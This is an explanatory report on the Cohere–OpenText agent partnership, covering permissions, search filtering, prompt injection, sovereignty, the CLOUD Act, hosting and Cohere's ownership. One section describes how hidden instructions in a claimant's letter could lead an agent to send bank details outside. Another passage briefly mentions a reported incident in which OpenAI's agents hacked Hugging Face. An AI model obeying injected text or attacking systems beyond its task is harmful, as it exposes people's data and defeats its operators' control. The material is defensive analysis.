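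The spending caps look like a real change. Each pass through the loop uses tokens, and an agent that keeps retrying a failed search can run up a bill overnight. Administrators can now limit how many requests and tokens a user or group consumes, and see each agent's usage. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar limits. A hospital would still have to decide what to do when an agent reaches its limit with half the month's invoices unchecked.

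Because Command A+ scored low on the index, being able to choose models could matter more to buyers. Teyssier said customers can swap the language model, the harness, the search and the embedding model. A hospital could keep North and use a stronger model for difficult contracts, though that might mean sending text to an outside supplier. Changing the embedding model means processing the whole archive again, because embeddings from different makers' models aren't comparable. According to the job advertisement, Cohere also develops its harness and language models together, so an outside model may not perform as well in North as its general scores suggest.

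Cohere hasn't published benchmarks or a price list for North 2. Teyssier noted that applications are harder to benchmark than models and said the company is working on data it can share. Until Cohere releases that data, buyers will have to run their own trials to find out whether the new harness is more reliable than the old one.

### How North could reach OpenText's records

The companies haven't published a design for the link between their products, so the following is inferred from what each already sells. North could access OpenText's records through an MCP server, a built-in connector or a direct interface that the two companies develop together.

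An MCP server, with a few tools such as "search records" and "get document", would be the quickest to deliver. OpenText's software would do the first search and apply its own permissions, so the records could stay where they are. If an agent made ten calls of half a second each, they would add only five seconds to a task that may take several minutes.

In this arrangement, Cohere would give up control over the quality of the search. Its reranker could only reorder what OpenText's search returned, and North would receive only the labels that OpenText chose to pass on.

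With a built-in connector, Cohere would write and maintain the link, as it does for SharePoint. A connector can query the archive live, much like an MCP server. It can also copy the records into Cohere's own index, where Parse, Embed and Rerank could all process them. Copying would be cheap at list prices. Parsing ten million pages costs $15,000, and Embed 5 Fast would process the text for another $400, assuming 500 tokens a page.

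Keeping the copy correct would be much harder. If the index updates nightly, an amendment that arrives at nine in the morning is missing from it for the rest of the day. When OpenText's software destroys a record on schedule, the connector has to delete it from Cohere's index too, and when someone loses access to a file, the index has to reflect that. A second copy would weaken one of the main reasons to keep records in OpenText's system.

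Cohere's *Crunchbase in North* already gives agents access to more than five million company profiles from its partner Crunchbase, a business database. Integrating this data was presumably easier because every subscriber can see much the same profiles, whereas two hospital employees who ask the same question may be allowed to see different documents.

A direct interface would take longest. OpenText could put Embed and Rerank inside its own search, so that Cohere's models ranked the records in place using version and permission labels. North could also check the archive for which document is in force before it plans a task. This would probably give the best answers, and it would not require a second copy. But the two companies would have to test every change together, and Cohere alone released four major products between late August and late October 2026. Customers would also find it harder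 to replace either company's software later.

An MCP link seems the most likely choice for a first version, at least if the companies mean to deliver in early 2027. OpenText's software already supports the standard, and Cohere tests its models on files that North reaches this way. The companies could add a closer link later. A buyer can find out which link is on offer by asking what North receives with each passage. If North receives only the text and a file name, the hospital's agent will be no better protected against the 30-day clause than it would be with an ordinary shared drive.

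## How agents are kept to the data they may use

At ALL IN, McMillan said the partnership aims to give agents access only to the right data, McLauchlan reports. The right data depends on who is using the agent. For example, a benefits officer in a government ministry may be allowed to read a claimant's letters and payment history but not a sealed medical report, while the ministry's doctor may read all three. An agent that serves both needs different limits for each. Software outside the language model has to enforce those limits, because nobody can rely on a model not to reveal a report it has already processed.

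Buyers appear to take the problem seriously. In a July VentureBeat survey cited by Kerner, 37 percent named limitations in security and permissions as the top risk of letting an AI provider control orchestration, compared with 23 percent who named lock-in to one supplier. The sample was self-selected, so the figures are a rough guide.

### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can use the access rights of the person it serves, usually called delegated rights, or it can have its own account. With delegated rights, when a ministry officer signs in, the ministry's identity system issues a token, a short-lived digital pass. The agent presents the token with each request, and the archive responds as it would to the officer. An agent with its own account has whatever rights an administrator has given that account.

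A separate account suits jobs that run without a user, such as a nightly check for claims with missing forms. It becomes dangerous when one account serves the whole staff. To be useful to everyone, the account needs every record that any employee may open. If U₁ is the set of records the first employee may open, U₂ the second's, and so on for n employees, the shared account can open

U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₙ

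which means every record that appears in at least one of the sets. Suppose the ministry has 40 officers, each with 150 claimants of their own. The account can open all 6,000 files, and an officer with the right question could get answers from 5,850 files that belong to her colleagues. If the doctors and fraud investigators use the agent too, their records are also within reach. The investigators may read informants' names but not medical reports, and the doctors may read medical reports but not informants' names. The shared account could put both into one summary, which no one in the ministry has the right to read.

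With delegated rights, the agent can open only data that the officer using it may open and that an administrator has approved for the agent, whoever is using it. The officer may also read her own personnel file, but an agent for benefit claims doesn't need it, so the administrator should not approve it for that agent.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone uses it to do things their own rights don't allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Canada's cyber security agency co-wrote, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent acting within its rights, which delays detection.

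Delegated rights give an agent the same access as the employee it works for, and many employees can still open old project folders that they should have lost access to years ago. This does little harm when employees have to find the folders themselves, but an agent can search all of them in seconds. A ministry should therefore expect to clean up its permissions before it connects an agent, whichever supplier it chooses.

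An agent with delegated rights still needs its own identity. Without one, the archive can't distinguish a file the officer opened from a file the agent opened in her name. The officer's identity should determine which records are available, and the agent's identity should show which software requested them.

### A claimant's file with sealed documents

Suppose a claimant has appealed the refusal of a disability benefit, and the officer asks an agent in North to assemble the file and send it to the appeals tribunal. The file has 24 documents in OpenText's archive, five of them medical reports that only the ministry's doctors may open. The companies haven't explained how the joint product would handle this, so the steps below follow general practice and what each company already sells.

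The officer signs in through the ministry's identity system, which North Admin, the platform's management console, can use. North then has to send the archive the officer's identity and that of the agent acting for her. If North connects through one general account, the archive cannot apply her permissions.

For each document, the archive compares the officer's rights with the list of people and groups who may open it. Nineteen documents pass and five fail. The guidance warns against systems that check rights once at startup and reuse the result, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow". Even without an attacker, if the officer loses access to a file by changing departments at noon, an agent that relies on the morning's check could still read it at three.

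The agent then retrieves the 19 documents. Deciding whether to tell the agent that five more exist is harder. If it isn't told, it may report that the file is complete, and the tribunal will decide the appeal without the medical evidence. If it receives their titles, one such as "Psychiatric assessment, March 2026" gives away much of what the seal was meant to protect. The best compromise would usually be a neutral notice that part of the file is sealed, with the name of the office to contact, though even that may reveal too much in a secret fraud investigation.

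Next, the agent combines the documents into one file and drafts a cover letter. The new file needs restrictions at least as strict as those on its contents. This is especially important in North 2 because it has shared libraries and memory. If a doctor's agent saved a summary of a sealed report in a shared library, the officer could read the summary without opening the report, and the archive couldn't block access because it would receive no request. Buyers should ask whether permissions still apply to information after it is saved in libraries and memory.

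A person should approve anything before it leaves the ministry, and North's autonomy policies can require this. The approval screen should show the recipient, the list of documents and the notice about the sealed part, because a manager can't catch a wrong address without seeing it. Managers who approve 80 such requests a day will probably stop reading them closely, so it makes sense to reserve approval for steps that are hard to undo.

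The ministry could also let the agent assemble the appeal file and leave the judgment about the claimant's disability to the officer. Cohere's *Usage Policy* lists automated determinations about people's access to essential services and benefits under "High Risk Activities". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which is for federal departments, distinguishes AI that describes what should be done from AI that can attempt to do it.

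Finally, the log should record the officer, the agent, the documents it received, the five refusals, the person who approved the letter and the address it went to. North and the archive will each hold part of this history. An auditor can join the parts easily if both products record the same task number, but matching them by time of day alone is much harder. The agent should not be able to edit the log, as the guidance recommends. The guidance also recommends holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it.

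### Filtering before or after the search

Agents can easily gather a whole file by its case number, but they more often search by meaning. In those searches, the stage at which software applies permissions affects both answer quality and the risk of a leak.

Suppose the officer asks what evidence shows that the claimant can't work full time. The search ranks passages by how well they fit the question and returns the top ten. Seven come from the sealed medical reports, since such evidence is usually in medical reports. If the software filters after the search, the officer gets only the other three. If it filters first, it searches only the documents she may read and can return ten permitted passages. The extra seven might include a letter from the claimant's employer that ranked fourteenth in the unfiltered list, which she would not otherwise have seen.

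A simple model gives a sense of how large the difference can be. If the officer may read a share p of the matching passages, and permitted passages are scattered at random through the ranking, filtering after a search for k passages leaves kp on average. The chance that it leaves none is

(1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 30 percent and k at ten, three passages remain on average, and the chance that none remain is about 3 percent. With p at 5 percent, that chance rises to about 60 percent, and the officer may wrongly conclude that the archive has nothing on the subject. The software can compensate by fetching more passages before it filters. To keep ten, it would have to fetch about 33 on average in the first case and 200 in the second. Results in real archives are often worse than in this model, because sealed passages tend to rank near the top for sensitive questions.

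A reranker should still discard weak matches among the permitted passages. Ten passages aren't always better than three, because the additional ones rank lower and may be irrelevant.

Filtering late also exposes sealed text to more software. A reranker, for example, may process the seven forbidden passages before the filter removes them, and copies could remain in temporary storage or error logs. Even a count of hidden results can leak information. If the screen shows "seven results hidden", an officer can search for one diagnosis after another and watch the number change. The worst arrangement gives the language model all ten passages and instructs it not to reveal the sealed ones, because the model could still reveal them by mistake, which a filter would prevent.

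Filtering first requires the search index to keep a copy of the permissions, and that copy can become outdated. A strict filter can also slow down searches by meaning or make them miss good matches, because many search systems save time by moving from one similar passage to the next and may run into long stretches of forbidden ones. A careful design would filter first with the index's copy of the permissions, then check the few chosen passages against the archive's current rules before releasing their text.

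How the two products connect will determine whether Cohere's or OpenText's software enforces these limits. A ministry can test them during a trial by putting an unusual made-up sentence in a sealed document, searching for it from the officer's account, and checking whether it appears in the answer, the logs or any temporary files.

### Prompt injection

Permissions determine what an agent can read, but not how it responds to what it reads. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as a single text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. An outsider can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will process, which is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

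Benefits offices are exposed because much of their work begins with letters from strangers. A letter could contain hidden text that leads the agent to send the claimant's bank details to an outside address. The agent acts with the rights of the benefits officer, who may read the bank details and send email. The archive and the mail system would therefore both allow the agent's actions, and the ministry would lose the data even though every permission was correct.

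Good permissions limit the damage from an injection. An agent with the officer's rights can leak records from her 150 files, while one with the shared account could leak from all 6,000. The ministry can reduce the risk further by restricting what the agent may do after it has read an outsider's text. For instance, it could let the agent send mail only to addresses already in the case file, or have one agent read incoming letters and let only another send anything. The guidance recommends separating agents by function, with strict controls on what passes between them. This separation removes the most direct way to leak records, but injection is still possible because the reading agent may pass on a misleading summary.

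Filters are meant to detect hidden instructions before the model acts on them. As an invented example, suppose a filter catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary letters. If an office receives 10,000 letters a month and ten contain attacks, staff would have to check about 110 flagged letters, of which nine or ten would be real attacks. On average, one attack would get through every two months. An attacker can also keep rewording the text. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be 64 percent.

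It is hard to know how real products compare with these invented figures. Without benchmarks for North 2, buyers cannot compare its injection filter's catch rate with a competitor's. The government agencies write that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They are also skeptical of the available tests, which cover only some real conditions and may give different results when the wording changes slightly. They think these weaknesses make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

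CIO's *Trust but verify*, an e-book on securing agents, cites a Ponemon Institute survey for OpenText in which 55 percent of organizations said they believed AI agents increase the risk of data theft, and 66 percent said agents make intrusions harder to detect. These figures measure concern, and OpenText sells products meant to address it. In a statement that Cohere provided to Kerner, Jacob Rideout, the chief technology officer of the security company HiddenLayer, said his team did not turn on agent workflows that take in untrusted data until "we could see and control what the agents were doing". That is a sensible rule, but it doesn't show how many attacks the controls would stop.

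McLauchlan writes that concern about agents and sensitive data has grown since a widely reported 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### What the Cyber Centre advises

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), is dated 10 September, six days before Cohere and OpenText announced their partnership. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the guidance, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) first published it on 1 May.

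The Cyber Centre advises organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A benefits file with sealed medical reports is sensitive, and so are many of the records that banks, insurers and ministries keep in OpenText's systems. On a literal reading, the Cyber Centre advises against much of what the joint product is for.

The same guidance could also be read more loosely, because it explains how to protect high-impact actions with human approval, which would be unnecessary if agents never performed any. It also recommends gradually giving an agent more access and independence as its operators learn its limits. The agencies base their caution on the current state of security practices, evaluation methods and standards, so they may relax it later. But they don't say what evidence would be enough, and a ministry that gives an agent medical files in 2027 would have to explain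 why it went beyond the advice.

A cautious ministry could start with an agent that answers officers' questions about published benefit rules. Errors would still matter, but the agent would have no personal data to leak. The Cyber Centre also suggests considering whether a simpler solution would do. Ordinary software can collect every permitted document under a case number without a language model, and instructions hidden in a letter can't change what it does. The ministry might need an agent only to write the cover letter.

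Canada's national AI safety institute has since published guidance on keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center, developed it as a playbook that organizations can adapt to their level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*.

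### How the companies' controls compare

Çelebi (2025) reported in *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment* that the version of North that Cohere released in August 2025, before North 2, already had strict access controls and audit trails for generated content. In North 2, administrators can also apply guardrails to individual agents. Riley says these guardrails screen for personal information and attempted prompt injection.

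At its customer event in November 2025, OpenText presented its "trust by design" model for securing agents. Joseph Blankenship, a research director at Forrester, lists its five parts as identifying sensitive data, securing identities, monitoring behavior, securing applications and being ready to respond. The table compares both companies' controls with the main points of the joint guidance.

| Advice | North Admin | OpenText |
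|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity and keys | Works with the customer's identity system; launch coverage doesn't mention keys for each agent | Secures identities as part of the model; also offers machine identity management |
| Grant only the rights a task needs | Sets roles and permissions; autonomy policies limit agents to authorized actions | Classifies sensitive data and controls which data agents can access |
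| Check rights again at every request | Launch coverage doesn't mention it | Promises "continuous control" of identities and data |
| Filter inputs for hidden instructions | Detects prompt injection, with settings for each agent | Scans application code for injection weaknesses |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Sends critical decisions to a person | Not one of the model's five parts |
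| Log and monitor what agents do | Logs all changes; shows activity in real time | Keeps audit trails on records; monitors behavior |
| Prepare for a compromised agent | Cohere cites continual testing, including simulated attacks | Readiness to respond is one of the five parts |

The two sets of controls complement each other fairly well, since North's are strongest over an agent's actions and OpenText's over its access to data. Neither company's description makes clear whether the archive would check the officer's rights again each time North requests a document. That depends on the interface, which they haven't disclosed.

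North and OpenText have similarly labelled injection checks that do different things. North looks for injected instructions while an agent is working. OpenText's code scanner examines an application's code for weaknesses that could permit injection, a feature Blankenship considers among the most advanced of its kind. The scanner would help the ministry's developers fix a careless design, but it wouldn't check claimants' letters for injected instructions.

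In a benefits office, almost every useful answer about a claimant contains a name, an address or a payment amount, so an agent would be useless if North's personal information filter blocked them all. Administrators can set guardrails for each agent, so they could let the officer's agent show personal data and forbid it for an agent that answers the public. The officer's agent would then depend on the archive's permissions to keep the sealed reports out of its answers, since the filter would let any personal data through.

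OpenText's behavior monitoring addresses a different weakness, which is that agents often act with valid credentials. OpenText's *5 steps to trust your AI agents* says this makes traditional security "blind to risky behavior". Monitoring could raise an alarm if an agent that normally opens 20 files an hour suddenly opened 2,000. It would be much less likely to notice a single email containing a claimant's bank details, because the agent normally sends email about claimants.

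OpenText has products for several parts of its model. Its Core Identity Foundation manages users' access across cloud and older systems, according to Technology Record's *OpenText Cybersecurity expands its portfolio to help organisations adopt AI securely*. Enterprise Security Tech describes Core Threat Detection and Response, which looks for subtle anomalies in user and machine behavior. At the 2025 event, Blankenship found security largely absent from the main stage and threat detection noticeably absent from the event as a whole, and wondered whether it was becoming less important to OpenText. OpenText may sell the monitoring part of "trust by design" separately, so a buyer that wants it should check that the joint product includes it.

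In the release that Insurance-Canada.ca carried, OpenText also says its Aviator products apply security controls and data lineage to every AI interaction. That promise covers OpenText's own agents. When an agent in North requests documents, the archive can record which ones it released, but only North can record what the agent then did with them.

North holds three certifications: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an outside auditor reviews whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers how the company manages information security, and ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI. The certifications are useful evidence that Cohere operates carefully, and public buyers often ask for them, but none measures how often an agent reveals a sealed document or follows instructions in a letter from an outsider.

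Customers will also need to know which rule applies when the two products' rules conflict. OpenText's archive might allow the officer to export the claimant's file while North's policy requires a manager's approval, or North might allow an export that the archive forbids. Applying the stricter rule each time is the safe choice. The ministry would also want one person authorized to change either rule, so that an officer with an appeal due that afternoon doesn't have to find two administrators.

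## How Canadian the stack is, layer by layer

Permissions that keep a benefits officer out of a sealed medical report can't stop a court from ordering the company that stores the report to hand it over, or a foreign supplier from ending its service. Worries like these drive demand for sovereign AI, a term that sellers define to suit their products.

Even people who broadly agree define it differently. In RBC's *The Trust Advantage*, a podcast episode about OpenText, the political scientist Janice Stein said sovereignty would keep core services and data free from coercion by outside powers. Tom Jenkins, OpenText's chair, called it control of your technology environment. Shannon Bell separated control over data from control over operations. A ministry writing a contract needs to be more specific, because the term covers at least four things:

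- **Storage:** the records and the computers that process them are in Canada.
- **Legal reach:** no foreign court or agency can compel anyone to hand over the records.
- **Ownership:** Canadians own and run the supplier.
- **Continuity:** the system keeps working if a foreign supplier withdraws.

A system can store its data in Canada on machines run by a foreign company. In 2025, BetaKit reported that the American company CoreWeave was about to open a data center in Cambridge, Ontario, with Cohere as a tenant. CoreWeave would run the machines there. Ottawa had committed up to $240 million to Cohere for a data center project with CoreWeave.

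The table applies the four senses to each layer of the stack, assuming that the ministry chooses computers in Canada.

| Layer | Storage | Legal reach | Ownership | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records (OpenText) | In Canada | US orders possible if OpenText can open the files | Canadian company with shares in Toronto and on NASDAQ | Installed software keeps running |
| Models (Cohere) | In Canada | Little risk if the ministry runs its own copy | Canadian company with many foreign investors | Strong for Command A+, which has an open license |
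| Orchestration (North) | In Canada | Logs and agent memory exposed if Cohere hosts them | Same as the models | Runs privately, but many connected programs are American |
| Data center | In Canada | Depends on the operator's foreign business | Canadian with Bell Canada or TELUS, American with CoreWeave | Best on the ministry's own premises |
| Chips | In Canada | US export law governs their sale | American designer, mostly Taiwanese manufacturing | Existing chips keep working, but replacements may not arrive |

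### What the US CLOUD Act can reach

Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in 2018, after a dispute in which Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors emails that it stored in Ireland. The act added section 2713 to title 18 of the US Code. That section requires a provider that receives a valid order to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Storing data on a server in Canada therefore doesn't exempt a provider from such an order.

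Prosecutors still have to meet several conditions. A US court must have jurisdiction over the company, and the company must have possession, custody or control of the data. The company must also offer a service that the law covers, such as email or computer storage and processing for the public. To get the contents of files, prosecutors usually need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime.

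Possession and custody mean that the company holds the files. Control is broader. US courts generally ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and some also ask whether it could get it in practice. A parent company may therefore have to produce files that its subsidiary holds.

US courts could have jurisdiction over OpenText even though its head office is in Waterloo. The US Justice Department's 2019 white paper on the CLOUD Act explains that jurisdiction over a foreign company depends on the nature, quantity and quality of its contacts with the United States. OpenText's NASDAQ listing is one such contact, and it brings duties to the US securities regulator. The listing alone might not be enough to establish jurisdiction in a case about a customer's files.

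OpenText's American business would probably matter more. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Enterprise AI and Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a recorded talk for public servants, Jenkins said OpenText had bought AT&T's business network and the software divisions of Dell and Hewlett-Packard. According to one of his slides, 98 percent of OpenText's $7 billion in revenue came from outside Canada, including 50 percent from Europe and 15 percent from Asia. That leaves about a third of revenue, or $2.3 billion, much of it presumably from the United States. With that much American business, OpenText would have a hard time arguing that American courts have no jurisdiction over it.

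Canadian companies faced this problem long before cloud computing. In 1982, a US appeals court upheld a contempt order against the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had an office in Miami, for withholding records held at its Bahamas branch. The bank had argued that Bahamian secrecy law prevented it from releasing them. Prosecutors had used a grand jury subpoena, which they can still use alongside the CLOUD Act.

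Whether OpenText could be made to hand over the benefits ministry's files depends mostly on who can open them. If OpenText hosts the archive, it possesses the files. If TELUS owns the machines and OpenText's staff administer the software, OpenText may still control the files through its administrator accounts. If the ministry runs everything itself and gives OpenText no remote access, OpenText has no files to hand over.

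Jenkins said on the podcast that dozens of countries had asked OpenText for a sovereign cloud free of the CLOUD Act. OpenText does so much business in the United States that it can't easily promise this for data its staff can open. It can more plausibly promise a system in which its staff can't open the data. A Government of Canada white paper on data sovereignty and public cloud similarly warns that Canada won't have full sovereignty over its data while a cloud provider operating in the country is subject to foreign law.

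American prosecutors have little reason to seek an order for a Canadian's disability file, and they can ask Canada for evidence through a treaty. A bank or a defense department would have more cause for concern. The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific way to challenge an order that conflicts with another country's law, but only if that country has a data agreement with the United States. Canada began negotiating one in 2022. Without an agreement, a provider has to rely on a judge's willingness to take foreign law into account.

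The European Union has a similar law. Since August 2026, its electronic evidence rules have let prosecutors order providers that offer services in the EU to produce data, wherever they store it. This could matter to Cohere's customers because the company plans a second headquarters in Berlin.

### Encryption keys and air-gapped systems

If a ministry encrypts its archive and keeps the only keys, OpenText can produce only unreadable data when a court orders it to hand over the files. The U.S. Justice Department describes the CLOUD Act as "encryption neutral", meaning it gives prosecutors no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

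An agent can't work on encrypted text. To find the evidence for a disability appeal, the system has to decrypt the claimant's letters, index them and give the relevant passages to the model. If OpenText or Cohere operates the computers that do this, its systems will hold readable text for at least a short time. The index needs protection too, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of a passage from its embedding. Customer-held keys therefore protect the stored archive well, but they give much less protection to text the agent is using. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, can shield data from the machine's operator during processing, which reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

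An air-gapped system runs on computers with no connection to outside networks. The ministry would install the archive, North and the models on its own machines and bring in updates by hand. Neither supplier would then have the records unless an employee shared some, for example by attaching a claimant's letter to a support request.

With an air gap, the ministry would need its own chips and people to maintain them. Its agent also couldn't email an appeal file to the tribunal, because the system would have no link to the outside world. Air gaps therefore make more sense for intelligence files than for an office that exchanges letters with the public all day.

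### Where the joint product could run

None of the coverage of the partnership says who will host the product. Shannon Bell told TechNX that clients want agents without giving up control over data, location or deployment, which suggests that customers will have some choice of host. Before the deal, each company had arrangements that could be used to host its half of the product.

| Arrangement | Where it runs | What it offers | Home of the host |
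|---|---|---|---|
| OpenText and TELUS, 2025 | TELUS data centers, including Rimouski, Quebec, and Kamloops, British Columbia | OpenText's cloud software and Aviator | Canada |
| OpenText and Google, November 2025 | Google's sovereign cloud in several parts of the world | OpenText's private cloud | United States |
| Cohere and Bell Canada, 2025 | Bell's AI data centers in Canada, with six announced for British Columbia | Cohere's models and North | Canada |
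| Cohere and SAP, February 2026 | SAP's sovereign cloud, which it operates in Canada | North's agents inside SAP's business software, as a plan | Germany |

The TELUS arrangement includes the broadest commitment on location, covering network operations as well as data and applications. According to e-ChannelNews, it includes a version of Aviator that runs entirely in Canada, for searching and summarizing. Those tasks are much narrower than the multi-agent work the companies now have in mind.

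Bell's arrangement is closer to what the joint product needs. BetaKit reports that Bell is Cohere's "preferred Canadian AI infrastructure provider" and that Cohere's models will be trained and hosted in Canada. Dan Rink, president of Bell's AI business, said the offer was for every level of the public sector, from federal departments to Indigenous governments. Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Bell and Cohere joined two other Canadian companies in a further plan to build sovereign AI infrastructure in Canada.

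Rival telecommunications companies therefore host the two halves of the partnership in Canada. Cohere and OpenText could pick one host, or they could leave the records with TELUS and run the models at Bell. With two hosts, passages from claimants' files would travel between them, and both would have to satisfy the ministry's auditors. Bell's investment arm has since invested in Cohere, which may influence the choice. Using the ministry's own data center would avoid having to choose between TELUS and Bell.

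SAP's plan could suit a ministry that already runs its finances on SAP's software. SAP promises "data residency and operational control" within Canada. Its parent company is German and has a large American business, so the arrangement is exposed to American law, as OpenText's is.

Google's role shows how flexibly OpenText uses the word "sovereign". When OpenText announced the Google arrangement, Shannon Bell called the company's commitment to sovereign AI "unwavering". In April 2026, OpenText (2026) announced a French offering that runs on Google's technology through S3NS, an alliance between Google and the French defense company Thales. Such systems can meet strict rules on data storage and who operates the machines, but they offer less continuity because the technology would still need updates from Google.

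The law does not always require local hosting. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, permits transfers of personal information abroad under certain safeguards, although Jenkins cited it on the RBC podcast as the basis for keeping each country's personal information within its borders. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses has no general rule that data must stay in the country. Particular contracts, provincial laws and government policies can be stricter, so a ministry has to check its own obligations.

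### If a foreign supplier withdrew

John Stackhouse, the podcast's host, asked about a "Trump kill switch", the fear that the United States could shut down parts of another country's economy by cutting off its technology. Jenkins answered that Canada has no better ally, but that a country should judge what others can do as well as what they intend. He was speaking about foreign powers in general, but the same test applies to each layer of OpenText's own product.

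The chips are the layer that most clearly depends on foreign companies. Cohere recommends running Command A+ on computers with Nvidia processors, which the American company designs and a Taiwanese company manufactures. In January 2025, the US government published a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. The rule exempted Canada and 17 other allies, and the next administration dropped it before it took effect, but Canada had no say in either decision.

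Losing access to new chips wouldn't shut down an existing system, though. Suppose the ministry owns eight processors and 5 percent of them fail each year. After three years, it would still have about seven on average, and the compressed version of Command A+ needs only two H100s. The ministry would gradually lose capacity and wouldn't be able to run larger new models. If it had rented a model over the internet from an American company, it could lose access in a day.

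Other foreign dependencies are easier to miss. Many of the office programs that North connects to, including Outlook and Gmail, belong to American companies. If the ministry's staff sign in through Microsoft and Microsoft withdrew its service, they might be unable to open North even though it was still running normally on site. The ministry could test for such dependencies by disconnecting each outside service for a day and recording which tasks fail.

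Command A+'s Apache 2.0 license is perpetual and irrevocable, so a ministry that has downloaded the model can keep using it even if Cohere closes or is sold. The ministry can also hire another company to maintain or adapt the model. But the license doesn't cover North, and the ministry would need separate rights to the search models.

An open license also weakens the case for a Canadian supplier. A ministry can download an open model from an American or Chinese company and keep it just as long, and several of those models score higher than Command A+. A ministry concerned only with continuity could choose the best open model from any country. Cohere's nationality matters more for ongoing work, such as support, security fixes and improvements to the model's French, and for deciding who will build the next version.

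### Who owns Cohere

OpenText's shares trade publicly, so its owners can live in any country and change every day. Cohere is private, and a merger and a large fundraising round are changing its ownership.

Under the agreement with Aleph Alpha that Cohere announced in September, the combined company will keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Aleph Alpha executives Ilhan Scheer and Samuel Weinbach will become its chief operating officer and chief research officer, respectively.

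Cohere and Aleph Alpha present their deal as a merger, but a source told BetaKit in April that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). In September, the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* that Cohere was in the "final steps" of the acquisition by 29 October.

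Ottawa announced its stake the same day. The stake is up to C$1.6 billion, or about US$1.14 billion, according to Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*. The money is part of Cohere's Series E, its latest funding round, which has a target of up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, also gives Bloomberg's valuation of US$20.5 billion, which excludes the new money. The two valuations agree, since US$20.5 billion is about C$28.8 billion at the exchange rate in Chang's figures, and adding the C$7 billion brings the total to roughly C$35.8 billion.

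If the round reaches its target and Ottawa invests the full amount on the same terms as everyone else, its share of the company will be about

1.6 / 35.7 ≈ 4.5 percent

A holding of that size doesn't normally give an investor control. Ottawa could have negotiated special rights, such as a veto over a sale, but it hasn't published any. *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) reports that venture capitalists are still asking what control the deal gives the government and which milestones Cohere has to meet.

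The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) lists the conditions attached to the public money in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It must also remain incorporated in Canada, keep a Canadian headquarters, invest in research partnerships, and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Ottawa will pay in stages, with regular reports on progress.

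These conditions deal mainly with jobs, investment and the company's legal home. None restricts foreign ownership or where Cohere keeps customers' data. The headquarters condition also allows a second headquarters in Berlin. The government can separately review foreign takeovers under the Investment Canada Act, which gives it some protection if an American company tries to buy Cohere.

Several of Cohere's investors are foreign. The German retail group Schwarz, an Aleph Alpha shareholder, leads the Series E with a pledge of 500 million euros. Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, are investing again. According to TechTarget, earlier backers include the investment arms of the American companies AMD and Salesforce, as well as the Canadian pension manager PSP Investments. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere has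 more than 60 investors in all. Without a public list of their shares and voting rights, nobody outside the company can say what proportion of it is Canadian.

### The case for buying Canadian, and the objections

Prime Minister Mark Carney argues that sovereignty now depends on the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms". A Canadian supplier answers to Canadian courts, and a minister can summon its managers to a meeting. It also gives the government an alternative when it bargains with American companies. There are few such suppliers, and Riehl describes Cohere and France's Mistral as the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China. Some buyers value sovereignty too. Donna Kidwell, the University of Toronto's chief information officer, said the university's partnership with Cohere was meant to demonstrate "secure, sovereign, human-centred AI".

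Cost is one objection, and Shannon Bell of OpenText largely accepts it. She said on the RBC podcast that public clouds offer economies of scale, and recommended a hybrid in which an organization keeps only its truly protected data in a sovereign cloud. Jenkins guessed that less than 10 percent of people's daily activity and data needs such protection. That figure would be far too low for the benefits ministry, where nearly every file contains personal information, though it may be right for a whole economy. The hybrid also depends on accurate labels, since one wrong label could send a medical report to the public cloud.

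Command A+'s low scores from Artificial Analysis support another objection, that Canadian buyers will get weaker models. At ALL IN, someone asked Weinbach whether the combined company could rival OpenAI and Anthropic. He said yes, and "That's why we're joining forces." The new money should help, but his answer is a forecast, and a ministry signing a contract in 2027 will get the models that exist then. The ministry could use North with a stronger outside model for work that involves no personal data. If it needed the outside model for most of its important work, it would still depend on a foreign system after paying for a sovereign one.

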